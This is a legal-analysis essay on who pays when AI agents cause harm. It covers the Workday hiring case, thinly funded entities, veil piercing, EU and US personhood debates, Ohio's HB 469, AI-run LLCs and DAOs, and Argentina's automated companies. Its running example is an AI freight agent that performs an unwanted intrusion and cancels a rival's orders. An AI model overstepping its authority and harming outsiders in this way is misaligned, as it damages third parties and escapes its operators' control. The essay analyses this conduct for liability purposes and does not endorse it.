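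The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin provisionally allowed a group action on the age claims in May 2025, reasoning that the effect of Workday's system on people over forty was a question common to them all. More than 15,000 people have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and refuse to certify wider classes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It also argues that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them.

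If Lin accepts the job-by-job argument, rejected applicants will still be able to argue agency in theory, but most will not be able to afford to prove it. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone. Meanwhile, Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, in force since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

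*Mobley* is of limited help to the freight broker's rival. No statute makes the developer liable as the broker's agent, and the broker would describe the developer as an independent contractor. Workday's software also allegedly did the job employers bought it to do, whereas the freight agent did something neither the broker nor the developer wanted. The rival can still use Lin's point that the delegated function matters more than whether a human or a machine performs it. A court that applied this to torts would ask what job the broker had delegated and hold the broker responsible for how its AI agent did that job.

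## Limited liability and thinly funded AI entities

The claims discussed so far help the rival in the freight case only if the broker has money. A broker that expects lawsuits can try to ensure that the liable party has almost none, and AI personhood might make this easy. The broker could put $50,000 into an agent that counts as a person, let it trade in its own name, and keep the other $4.95 million out of the rival's reach. The rival would win a $2 million judgment against the agent but collect only $50,000.

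The strongest argument for the exclusion statutes is that companies could use AI personhood as a shield against liability. Banteka (2021), in *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, reports that other scholars had already raised this concern. Banteka also examined US court decisions since 1809 that recognised artificial entities as persons, and concluded that they do not support recognising AI. But a broker can already protect its assets in a similar way under ordinary company law.

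### How a company's debts stay its own

Shareholders are not liable for their company's debts. Someone who puts $50,000 into a company that later owes $2 million can lose only the $50,000. Likewise, a shareholder's personal creditors can take the shares but not the company's property.

Limited liability makes it safer to invest in a business that someone else runs. Without it, a small shareholder in a railroad could lose their house if a train derailed, and would have to monitor the managers closely. A parent company usually monitors its subsidiary anyway, and *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) notes that many of these benefits do not apply when the owner is a parent company.

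A bank that lends to a thinly funded subsidiary can charge more interest or demand a guarantee from the parent. The freight broker's rival never agreed to become a creditor, so it had no chance to do either. Muchlinski (2010), in *Limited liability and multinational enterprises*, argues that corporate groups can treat such involuntary creditors unjustly by shifting risks onto them that the business is better able to bear.

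Courts sometimes set aside the legal separation between a company and its owner, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They usually ask whether the owner treated the company as an extension of itself, for example by paying personal bills from its account, or used it to commit fraud or injustice. Victims often complain that the owner gave the company too little money, but Akey and Appel cite research finding that courts rarely, if ever, pierce the veil for this reason alone.

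The best-known example is *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case in which a taxi had run down a pedestrian. Its owner, William Carlton, had allegedly split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. New York's highest court held that the companies' lack of money was not enough reason to make Carlton pay, reasoning that the legislature could raise the insurance minimum if it was too low.

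A parent company can also be liable for its own actions, in which case the victim doesn't need to pierce the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent must pay to clean up a subsidiary's toxic site if the parent itself ran the facility. ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From Michigan Decision Imposing Over $120 Million in Clean Air Act Penalties Against Coke Plant Parent* describes a court applying that case to a plant's ultimate parent and two companies in between. Under that test, the parent must have taken active steps, and having the authority to take them was not enough.

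If the broker chose the agent, wrote its instructions and gave it access to systems, the rival could sue the broker directly, whichever subsidiary's name was on the account. The broker could weaken that claim by leaving those decisions to the subsidiary. An AI agent makes this easier because it can make decisions that would otherwise require the broker's staff.

The exclusion statutes do not prevent this. In Utah the broker cannot make its agent a person, but it can form a company with $50,000 and have that company use the agent. AI personhood would make the victim's position worse only if it gave the owner cheaper or stronger protection than a subsidiary does. The protection could well be stronger. An owner who sets up a dozen empty companies leaves evidence of a scheme, but if a statute automatically made every agent a separate person, the law itself would create the separation, and a court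 looking for abuse by the owner might find none.

### Why a thin entity skips the safeguard

Limited liability also makes the harm more likely. Suppose a $2 million intrusion has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, and a safeguard costing $10,000 a year would prevent it. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. A broker with $5 million would buy it, because the broker would have to pay the whole loss.

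An entity with only $50,000 can lose no more than that. Its expected loss is 1 percent of $50,000, or $500, so skipping the safeguard saves it an average of $9,500 a year. The rival bears the remaining $19,500 of expected harm.

A safeguard is financially worthwhile only if it costs less than the chance of harm multiplied by what the entity stands to lose. If the safeguard costs $10,000 and the chance of harm is 1 percent, the entity must have more than $1 million at stake ($10,000 divided by 0.01).

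| Entity's assets | Expected yearly loss without the safeguard | Is a $10,000 safeguard worth buying for the entity? |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $500 | No |
| $500,000 | $5,000 | No |
| $1 million | $10,000 | Breaks even |
| $2 million or more | $20,000 | Yes |

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to be careful or to cut back on a risky activity, which seems cheaper to them than it really is. They also have little reason to insure voluntarily. A fair premium for $2 million of cover would be about $20,000 a year, which is a poor purchase for an entity whose expected loss without it is $500.

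Strict liability does not solve the problem and can make it slightly worse. Suppose the safeguard only cuts the yearly chance of harm from 1 percent to 0.25 percent. It is still worth its cost, because it prevents $15,000 of expected harm. Under a negligence rule, an entity that buys the safeguard owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, because it has been careful. Buying it therefore removes the entire 1 percent risk of having to pay, which makes it worthwhile for any entity with more than $1 million. Under strict liability, the entity must still pay for the remaining accidents, so the safeguard removes only three-quarters of the risk and is worthwhile only for an entity with more than about $1.33 million.

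*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which many businesses use AI and each decides how much to spend on checking the AI's work. Businesses that bear only part of the harm they cause check too little, and as their share approaches zero they stop checking altogether. An entity with $50,000 bears at most 2.5 percent of a $2 million loss, a share close to zero. The paper recommends strict liability and compulsory insurance to make businesses bear more of the risk, but only insurance helps when the business has no assets.

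### Evidence from toxic waste

Nobody has measured this effect for AI agents, but Akey and Appel measured it for industrial pollution. Before *Bestfoods*, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's site. In some regions, the parent had to pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have, while in others the government had to pierce the corporate veil. *Bestfoods* rejected the broader tests, so parents gained protection for plants in the first group of regions, while little changed in the second.

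Akey and Appel compared the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using emissions that plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. In their main tests, they compared plants with the same parent and controlled for nationwide trends in each chemical, so poor management by a parent company or a nationwide shift toward one solvent could not easily explain the result.

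In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released about 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17 percent. Output did not change noticeably, so higher production does not explain the increase. The plants also made at least 15 percent fewer of the equipment and process changes that reduce pollution.

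Other results suggest that limited liability was the cause. Plants without a parent company had nothing to gain from the ruling, and their emissions did not rise. The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker credit. The judgment-proof problem predicts this, because a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. Subsidiaries also became more likely to have a credit score that signals a high risk of late payment.

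The size of the increase is less certain than its direction, because nearly 85 percent of the plants' reports listed no ground emissions. However, Akey and Appel found a similar increase, 7.5 to 9.6 percent, when they looked only at plants that had polluted the ground before the ruling.

More recent evidence comes from a study of chemical companies, summarised in Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* (2024). High-polluting sites were more likely to be found further down the corporate hierarchy when the parent was based in a state with strict environmental policies. The pattern nearly disappeared among parents based in lenient states. This is only an association, and companies may have other reasons to keep old plants in separate subsidiaries, but it is what one would expect if they were trying to limit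 their liability.

The pollution figures may understate what would happen with AI agents. Parent companies that gained protection from cleanup costs still had to obey detailed rules on handling waste at working plants, which gave them another reason to be careful. An AI freight agent is subject to far fewer such rules and is much easier to move to another company than a chemical plant.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

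The same worry dominated the European debate about giving robots legal personality. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution put "electronic persons" last in a list of options for the European Commission to study, and reserved the idea for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Earlier options included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another would have limited the liability of manufacturers, owners and users in exchange for contributions to such a fund, which would guarantee compensation for victims.

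In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected to the European Parliament's idea of giving robots legal personality. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also rejected the comparison with companies, because human beings represent and direct a company. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission concluded that personality was unnecessary, since the law could attribute the harm to existing people and companies. It added that a robot's liability would mean little unless the robot had assets, and that giving it a fixed fund would in effect cap what victims could recover.

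The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the most influential academic case against legal personhood for AI in their 2017 article *Of, for, and by the people*. They accepted that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person. But they worried that people would use such persons to escape liability, and that an artificial person might violate someone's rights without anyone being able to hold it to account. Diamantis later proposed treating an algorithm as a company's employee, which avoids both problems by keeping the company liable.

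A separate legal person can protect its creators from its debts even when no law expressly gives them limited liability. For example, in the 1980s more than twenty governments belonged to the International Tin Council, which bought tin to support its price. The council ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and its creditors sued the member governments. In 1989 Britain's highest court ruled that the council was a separate legal person and that its members did not owe its debts.

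*From Slaves to Synths?* argues that company law already struggles with owners who take risks at other people's expense, and that giving AI similar protection from liability would make the problem worse. This is a strong objection to limited liability for AI agents, but a weaker one to legal personality, which the law can grant without limiting liability.

### Personhood without the shield

General partnerships show how that can work. In most US states a partnership is a legal entity separate from its partners and can own property and be sued, but the partners must pay its debts with their own money if the partnership cannot. A legislature could make an AI agent a person on the same terms, treating its operator as a partner. As the tin case suggests, the legislature would have to write the operator's liability into the statute, since a court might otherwise treat the agent's debts as the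 agent's alone.

Under such a statute, the freight broker would have no shield from liability. But the rival would gain no more from the agent's legal personhood than from a simple rule making operators pay. The statute would answer the main objection to AI personhood, but leave little reason to want it when the operator is solvent and known.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would keep limited liability for the human owners of companies that AI systems run. The owners would still lose their investment. Courts could pierce the veil if the company had too little capital, and an owner who ordered the harm or carelessly created the system would be directly liable. Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay for harm they could not practically have prevented deters nothing. They also expect limited liability to encourage people to register their agents, but would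 accept unlimited liability if experience showed that owners should pay more.

The argument about deterrence leaves out the owner's decision to use the agent. An owner who cannot prevent a particular intrusion can still run fewer agents or give them narrower tasks, and has more reason to do so if the owner bears the losses. The argument also doesn't justify leaving the rival with the loss, since the rival could not have prevented the intrusion either. The point about registration is better, because a victim who can find an entity with $50,000 is slightly better off than one who can find nobody.

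A legislature could instead keep limited liability and require the agent to have money. Leibo and colleagues suggest registered capital or insurance, modelled on the fund that Roman owners gave the people they enslaved. In the freight example, $1 million of capital would be just enough to make the safeguard worth buying, but a rival that lost $2 million would still recover only half. Insurance could cover the whole loss, although it would encourage care only if the insurer could check for the safeguard and charge less to entities that had it.

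Such a fund does not require legal personhood. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites Spanish law, under which "entities without legal personhood" have their own tax numbers, can hold assets separately, and can be sued or fined in their own names. The paper suggests treating AI agents the same way, so that damages would come from a dedicated pool, such as a prepaid budget for computing power.

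The same paper compares the pool to an investment fund, whose management company does not have to pay the fund's debts. If the pool held $50,000 and the operator owed nothing beyond it, the rival would be in the same position as if it were suing a thinly funded artificial person. The cap on what the operator owes protects the operator, and a legislature can impose such a cap whether or not it calls the agent a person. An exclusion statute that bans the label therefore does not necessarily prevent the harm its supporters fear.

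### When capital requirements fail

Whether capital requirements work depends on how easily businesses can avoid them. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analysed this in a November 2026 paper, *Personhood for AI Entities*. Solum (2026) reprints the abstract in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of separate assets and limited liability, and asks when it still leaves people with enough reason to be careful.

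Creating AI entities costs almost nothing, so an owner can split one business into many of them. Suppose the law requires an entity to hold $50,000 for each agent it runs. A broker with forty agents in a single entity must hold $2 million, which would cover the rival's entire loss. If the broker puts each agent in its own entity, the entities still hold $2 million in total and comply with the rule, but the rival can recover only $50,000. Zucca finds that most of the liability protection remains even if each entity contains a few units of activity. With three agents in each, the rival could recover $150,000, or 7.5 percent of its loss.

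Arbel and colleagues doubt that owners would create so many entities, because each one costs money to register and fund. They note that AT&T has not divided itself into millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But Carlton allegedly used ten companies for twenty taxis, and shipping companies often put each vessel in a separate subsidiary. A registration fee of a few hundred dollars is also small compared with the $9,500 a year that a thin entity saves by skipping the safeguard. A high flat minimum, such as $1 million for every entity, would discourage splitting much more effectively, but it would also stop a small business from giving a harmless scheduling agent its own entity.

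Zucca also worries that many entities run on the same model, so one defect can affect all of them at once. Suppose a thousand entities each have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $2 million loss. If the failures are independent, about ten happen each year and cost $20 million, and an insurer with $40 million could pay in nearly every year. If all the failures come from one shared defect, losses are zero in ninety-nine years out of a hundred and $2 billion in the other. The average yearly loss is the same, but the shared defect might bankrupt an insurer that could handle independent failures.

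The market for AI models makes this a realistic problem. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for 80 percent of the market, so a flaw in one company's model could quickly spread to every application built on it. The paper also notes that even a new model without flaws can change the risks by giving agents new abilities. A court ruling that expands liability would also raise the expected losses of many insured businesses at once.

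A model's developer is best placed to prevent a defect that can cause harm everywhere, but Zucca finds that under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of that harm. The abstract compares this to securitization, in which a lender bundles loans and sells claims on them to investors. Having passed on the risk, the lender has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay. The developer is like the lender, and the victims are like the investors who lose money once the first layer of protection runs out. But the victims never chose the risk and cannot set a price for it.

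Zucca finds that an AI developer would take efficient care only if it had to bear nearly all of the loss that the businesses using its model cannot pay. By comparison, regulators usually make the originator of a securitization keep at least 5 percent of the risk. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, the developer would have to bear the full harm that its defects cause, presumably because customers will not pay extra for safety they cannot see.

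In the example of a thousand entities with $50,000 each, the entities could pay $50 million of the $2 billion, leaving $1.95 billion unpaid. A developer responsible for 5 percent of the unpaid amount would owe $97.5 million. Since the failure has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the developer's expected cost is $975,000 a year. It would therefore refuse to spend $1 million a year on a fix that prevented $20 million of expected harm.

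Zucca concludes that rules aimed only at keeping companies solvent can also leave the prevention of rare, shared failures almost entirely unrewarded. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5 percent probability, so the rule requires no capital for disasters with less than a 0.5 percent chance of happening in a given year. If a developer under such a rule cut the chance of the shared failure from 1 percent to 0.4 percent, it would no longer need any capital for that failure, although the expected harm would still be $8 million a year. Cutting the chance again, to 0.04 percent, would prevent another $7.2 million of expected harm a year without reducing the capital requirement.

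Zucca accepts that limited liability can work for AI entities if the law combines the liability of all entities under common control, so that splitting into several entities brings no advantage. Developers must also be liable for harm from defects in their models and hold enough capital to pay for it. Legislators should judge capital rules by whether they encourage care, as well as by whether they prevent insolvency.

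These results come from a theoretical model, so they show which incentives matter but not how strongly businesses respond to them. The condition about developers would also be hard to apply to a small company that gives its model away and has little capital. However, none of the conditions depends on whether an AI agent is a legal person. A broker can split its business among ordinary companies today, and a legislature could combine their liability without amending an exclusion statute.

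### Ohio's section 1357.11

Section 1357.11 of the Ohio General Assembly's House Bill 469 is meant to deal with thinly funded companies, but division (A) first limits the liability of their parent companies, controlling entities and "key stakeholders". A victim can use veil piercing to hold them liable for violations of the bill only by proving one of three things.

The victim can show that someone intentionally underfunded an AI-related company to avoid paying damages, or used a corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for harm caused by AI. The victim can instead show that the parent company directly controlled decisions about the AI system while trying to avoid liability through layers of companies.

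Despite its opening words, this division would probably help victims. Under the Ohio Supreme Court's current test, a victim must prove that the owner controlled the company so completely that it had no will of its own, that the owner used that control to commit fraud or a similarly unlawful act, and that the victim suffered a loss as a result. The bill lists three grounds and would require proof of only one. One of them is deliberate underfunding, which courts have rarely accepted as enough by itself.

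Every ground depends at least partly on motive, which is a weakness. If the freight broker had put its agent in a subsidiary with $50,000, the rival would have to prove that the broker did so to avoid paying damages. The broker could answer that software costs little to run and that $50,000 was plenty for the subsidiary's expenses. A court might infer the motive from how little money the subsidiary had compared with the harm it could cause, but the bill does not require this. The rival would have a better chance on the ground of direct control if the broker had chosen the agent's task and what it could access. Even then, the rival would have to show an attempt to use "layered corporate entities", and the broker would argue that a single subsidiary does not fit that description.

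Division (B) seems to go much further. It bars companies from relying on exemptions in Ohio's corporation laws, or in any other state statute, "to evade responsibility for direct harm" from AI. Those laws include the ones that protect shareholders and members of limited liability companies. Read literally, division (B) could remove limited liability whenever an AI system directly harms someone, which would make the three grounds in division (A) unnecessary.

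A court would probably avoid that result, because judges try not to read one part of a section as cancelling another. It could interpret "evade" as requiring a bad motive, so that division (B) would reinforce division (A) rather than replace it. The rival would reply that division (B) names "reckless, negligent, or deceptive conduct", and that people can be negligent without trying to evade anything. Both readings are reasonable, so no one would know how much protection a parent company had until the parties litigated the question.

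The rival might not need to pierce the veil. A parent that directed its subsidiary's agent would have exercised authority over the agent, which makes the parent an "owner" under the bill and directly responsible for the harm. This definition resembles the broad control tests that the Supreme Court rejected for toxic sites in *Bestfoods*, but the Ohio legislature is free to adopt such a test for AI. Division (A) should not block this claim, since it limits only veil-piercing liability.

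The drafters could make the section clearer by replacing the test of motive with a comparison of amounts. A parent would pay whatever its subsidiary's assets and insurance could not cover, up to the harm a reasonable business would have expected the agent could cause. The rival would then need evidence about the agent's access and the subsidiary's accounts, which is much easier to obtain than proof of why the broker's managers formed the company.

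## Companies run by AI agents: a way around the exclusion

An AI agent that cannot be a legal person may still be able to act through a company, which is a legal person and can own property, sign contracts and sue. None of the four enacted exclusion statutes expressly forbids a company from letting software make all its decisions. In *The Personhood Predicament*, a June 2026 podcast, Forrest and Caravello raise the possibility of a company whose only asset and only means of acting is an AI model.

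The idea of a company run by computers predates AI agents. Reyes (2021), in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, retells a story that the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen published in 1986 about a widget maker called Personless Corporation. The company grows, goes public, buys back all its shares, dismisses its staff and hands management to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that this would change little about its legal status, since it could still enforce its contracts and would still have to perform them.

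### Bayern's route

In articles from 2014 and 2015, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern showed how someone might build such a company under existing American law. Bayern used the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves in a contract called the operating agreement.

A human forms an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act as a particular piece of software determines. The human then withdraws, and the company continues under the software's control without any members.

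Nobody disputes that one person can form an LLC. Tying the LLC's decisions to software is also fairly safe legally, because LLC law gives members wide freedom to set internal rules. LLC statutes generally require a manager to be a person, so the software cannot be one. Bayern's agreement instead obliges the company to follow the software's output, much as a supply contract might oblige a company to pay the price shown in a published index.

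Scholars disagree about the withdrawal. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have adopted versions of a uniform LLC act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that an operating agreement could override this rule and let the company continue, because the rule is not on the uniform act's list of those an agreement cannot change. Matthew Scherer disputed Bayern's theory in 2018, and Bayern defended it in a 2019 essay.

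No American court appears to have decided the point. The objection seems stronger because an operating agreement is, by definition, an agreement of the members. Once the last member has left, it is hard to say whose agreement it is or who could enforce it. Bayern's fallback is to make two LLCs each other's only member. Each company then always has a member, so the 90 days never begin, and no human owns either company.

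The freight broker would not need to take the disputed step of withdrawing. It could remain a passive member of an LLC holding $50,000, with the same limited liability, and keep the profits it would give up by withdrawing. Its withdrawal matters to the rival mainly when the company cannot pay, because a court can pierce the corporate veil only if the company has an owner.

### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, accepted that Bayern's route works and was alarmed by it. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki suggested ways to extend it to limited partnerships and corporations, and predicted that companies without human controllers would prosper first in crime, terrorism and other antisocial business, where they have the greatest advantage over human competitors, who risk prison. A company would also give the software an identity, letting it trade and accumulate wealth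 without revealing that no human was in charge.

LoPucki doubted that governments could stop algorithms from controlling companies. An algorithm can control most kinds of company in most countries, and a company can move its registration if one government objects. American states also compete for registrations and do not know who controls the companies they register. In 2021 Congress tried to fix this by requiring most companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. LoPucki's complaint about secrecy is therefore about as strong now as it was in 2018.

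The argument is weaker on access to banking, because American banks generally have to identify a human who controls a company before opening an account for it. A company with no humans would have to find someone to pose as its controller or use cryptocurrency. Those obstacles would slow a legitimate business more than a criminal one, which fits LoPucki's prediction.

### Do the exclusion statutes block the route?

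Idaho's law deals with companies most directly, and its saving clause protects them. Idaho had recognised LLCs for decades before the clause's July 2022 cut-off, so an Idaho LLC that lets an AI agent make its decisions is still an LLC.

Liebman notes that Linda Halsey's 2024 call for Idaho to repeal its ban rests on the ban's conflict with these "autonomous corporations". If an AI system makes every decision for a company that can own property and go to court, it can still get most of the practical benefits of the personhood that Idaho denies it. Blomquist and colleagues reprint a summary that describes Halsey's approach to revisiting the law as "measured".

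AI-run companies do conflict with the law, but more with its purpose than with its text. The legal person is the company, which would still exist and owe its debts if its managers deleted the software. A judge can therefore recognise the company and deny the software personhood without contradiction. Halsey is right that the ban accomplishes little against anyone willing to register a company, but repealing it would not get the freight broker's rival any more money. To recover more than the $50,000 in the company, the rival needs someone else to be liable.

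A company with no members is a harder case for Idaho. The exclusion applies "notwithstanding any other provisions of law", so it overrides the LLC statute where they conflict. A judge could reason that a company consisting only of an AI system is a way of granting personhood to AI, and that Idaho did not recognise this kind of entity in 2022.

Utah's law has no saving clause, but it only forbids public bodies to grant or recognise personhood "in" an AI system. An official who registers an LLC recognises the company, not the AI system running it. North Dakota and Tennessee exclude AI from the definition of "person" but still treat organisations as persons. Tennessee's wording, which also excludes software programs, might stop someone from appointing an AI system to a post that a statute reserves for a "person". Bayern's route avoids that problem because the software never holds a post.

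None of the four laws therefore stops a broker from putting an AI agent in charge of a thinly funded LLC. At most, they give a judge a reason to reject Bayern's final step. An exclusion statute could close the rest of the gap only by regulating who may run a company, as legislators in Ohio have proposed.

### Ohio's section 1357.04

Under section 1357.04 of the Ohio General Assembly's House Bill 469, AI systems may not be "designated, appointed, or serve as any officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and any purported appointment is void. Caravello thinks this directly addresses the company whose sole asset is an AI model, because such a company would still need a human in those posts. But that human can still leave the decisions to the AI.

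Suppose the broker's LLC names an employee as manager, and the employee approves everything the agent proposes without reading it. Nobody has designated or appointed the agent to any position, but the rival could argue that it "serves" in a similar role, since that verb describes what someone does rather than their title. I don't expect most courts to agree, because the employee has the power to refuse, and a manager who always follows an adviser's advice is still the manager. The rival's reading might also make it unlawful for a hotel manager to accept every room price an algorithm recommends.

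Bayern's operating agreement is more open to legal challenge because it removes the power to refuse the program's decisions. A company that has bound itself in writing to follow a program has arguably designated the program to a role similar to a manager's, no matter who signs the documents.

Even a clear breach of the section would do little for the rival. The only stated consequence is that the appointment has no effect, which does not make anyone pay for the cancelled orders. Voiding the appointment could even harm innocent trading partners. If the agent, acting as manager, had hired a trucking company, the LLC might argue that nobody with authority had made the contract.

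The rival is unlikely to get much compensation from the human manager instead. Managers are personally liable for wrongs they take part in, and approving the cancellations without reading them may have been careless. But the rival would have the same difficulty recovering purely economic loss as in a suit against the broker, and few employees could pay $2 million.

The bill's definitions weaken it further. The "owner" who must answer for harm and the "person" who receives an AI system's assets can both be companies, so the LLC that uses the agent could be both. The bill's text would therefore often let responsibility stop with the LLC, although Forrest and Caravello describe the bill as ensuring that it stops with a human. To hold the broker liable, the rival would have to show that the broker also exercised authority over the agent, or satisfy the bill's rules on veil piercing.

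British company law offers a better model for companies where software makes the decisions and a human signs off on them. It treats a person whose instructions the directors usually follow as a "shadow director", who owes many of a director's duties. Software cannot be a shadow director because it is not a person, but Ohio could apply the same idea to whoever sets the software's goals and takes the profits. It could make that person or company liable to outsiders when the official managers merely approve the software's decisions.

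### When nobody files the form

A group that runs a business through software without registering a company does not escape liability by doing so, and can end up with far more of it. The evidence comes from cases involving decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose rules are partly written into programs on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Token holders can usually vote on what the organisation does. Most DAOs do not use AI to make decisions, so these cases are only a partial guide to AI-run businesses.

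The founders of bZx, a platform for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money, transferred control from an LLC to a DAO in 2021. One of them told users that the change would help protect the business from regulators. The federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the organisation, by then renamed Ooki DAO, and delivered the court papers through a help chat box and an online forum. Judge William Orrick ruled in December 2022 that the DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued. Nobody came to defend it, and in June 2023 Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered its website shut down.

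Users of the same platform sued after a hacker tricked one of its developers and stole about $55 million. In March 2023 Judge Larry Burns allowed their negligence claim to proceed, finding it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership and that its token holders were partners. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria reached a similar conclusion about Lido DAO, which pools cryptocurrency so that its users can earn rewards. Lido had argued that it was not a legal entity. Chhabria allowed an investor's securities claim to continue against Lido and three venture capital firms that had allegedly helped run it, but dismissed the claim against a fourth firm because the complaint did not show that it had done more than invest.

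These decisions don't settle the law, because none followed a contested trial. Burns and Chhabria ruled only on whether the complaints could proceed, and Ooki DAO lost by default. But the decisions apply an old US rule that two or more people who run a business for profit as co-owners are general partners, and therefore personally liable, whether or not they meant to form a partnership.

In the freight case, suppose four brokers had shared one AI agent and its profits without forming a company. If a court held the partnership liable for the $2 million, the rival could ultimately collect all of it from whichever broker had the money. If the four had put the agent in an LLC with $50,000, the rival would normally get only $50,000. The partnership rule can therefore make people personally liable when they don't form a company because they think software has removed the need for one. But the rule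 applies only when people own the business together, so an agent that nobody co-owns has no partners to hold liable.

Several states now offer DAOs the legal form that those defendants lacked. Wyoming's 2021 statute lets a DAO register as a kind of LLC and, as first enacted, allowed it to declare itself "algorithmically managed". In 2024 Wyoming added a separate form for nonprofit DAOs with at least 100 members. Utah's DAO statute, which took effect in January 2024, makes the DAO a legal entity separate from its members, who are generally not liable for its debts. Victims can therefore sue a registered entity, but they can no longer try to collect from every member as a partner.

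Utah's DAO statute came only months before its exclusion statute. Tennessee passed a DAO law in 2022, four years before it excluded AI from the definition of "person". These dates are good evidence that neither legislature meant its exclusion to deprive a company of legal status because software runs it. Courts try to read a state's statutes as compatible, and can easily do so here by treating the organisation as the person and the software as its equipment.

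### Should the law allow AI managers?

Reyes wants the law to stop treating all AI-run companies alike, and criticises scholars of AI personhood for concentrating on conscious machines that do not exist, or for worrying about unpredictable software without asking how people use it. The law gives rights to artificial persons in order to protect human beings, to uphold social values, or simply for convenience. Reyes argues that lawmakers should decide which of these purposes a particular autonomous business serves, and fit its legal treatment to how its technology works and who depends on it.

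Under Reyes's approach, the law might readily accept an LLC whose software pays out insurance claims by a fixed formula, with a human able to stop it. It could set stricter requirements for an LLC whose agent chooses its own methods and can enter other firms' systems. This is more work for officials than a flat ban or a flat permission, because they have to examine each kind of system. But unlike the word "person", it directs their attention to the features that determine how likely an outsider is to suffer harm.

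Rhee (2025) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that if AI had self-awareness and agency, the law could let an AI system serve as a manager in its own right. This would be worthwhile only if AI created more value as a manager than as a tool, which Rhee thinks economic and legal theory suggest it would. Current law requires the managers of corporations to be human, but other firms, such as LLCs, may have a company as manager. Rhee would keep that division and allow AI managers only in private firms that are not corporations, because corporations are more consequential and their failures can harm more people.

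The exclusion statutes in Idaho and Utah rule out Rhee's proposal because it requires the AI manager itself to be a legal person. Reyes's approach relies on the company's personhood, so those states could adopt much of it without repealing anything.

Rhee's dividing line also does not suit the problem of compensating victims. A public corporation usually has assets, auditors and insurers, and a victim can often collect from it. But Rhee would permit AI managers in a private LLC, such as the one with $50,000 that the freight broker would use to limit its losses. A condition based on risk, such as insurance that grows with what the agent can access, would protect the rival better than one based on the type of company.

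### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has proposed giving AI-run companies an explicit place in company law. President Javier Milei's administration sent Congress a bill to replace the country's companies law on May 29, 2026, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. El Cronista reports that under current law, a company must have members who are humans or legal entities represented by humans. Milei argued in the *Financial Times* that limited liability had made earlier economic innovation possible, and that companies operated by AI agents would need it too. In a reply, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal status for such companies could give AI a "master key" to financial and political systems.

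Article 14 of the government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) creates the "automated company", a company of any ordinary type that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its normal operations. It must declare this in its founding document and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable to outsiders, with its own assets, for harm that its algorithms or agents cause.

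The draft bill grants legal personality to the company, although ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), a story from the news agency EFE, reports that it grants it to AI. Article 1 also requires a company to have one or more persons as members, so a founder could not simply withdraw, as the founder does in Bayern's final step. However, a company with one member can be the only member of another, so there may be several companies between an AI-run company and the nearest human.

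The draft sets separate, stricter rules for DAOs, whose administrators must be human. The promoter who sets up a DAO is personally liable for its early obligations until it is properly registered. The Next Web (2026) reports that the bill also requires a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply.

Article 14 would be better than American law for the freight broker's rival in one respect. It makes the company liable for harm its AI agent causes and does not mention fault, so the rival could argue that it does not have to prove that anyone was careless or find a human wrongdoer. But the company pays only from its own assets. Article 18 limits the members' liability to what they promised to contribute, except in a "simple" company, and Article 14 sets no minimum capital or insurance for automated companies.

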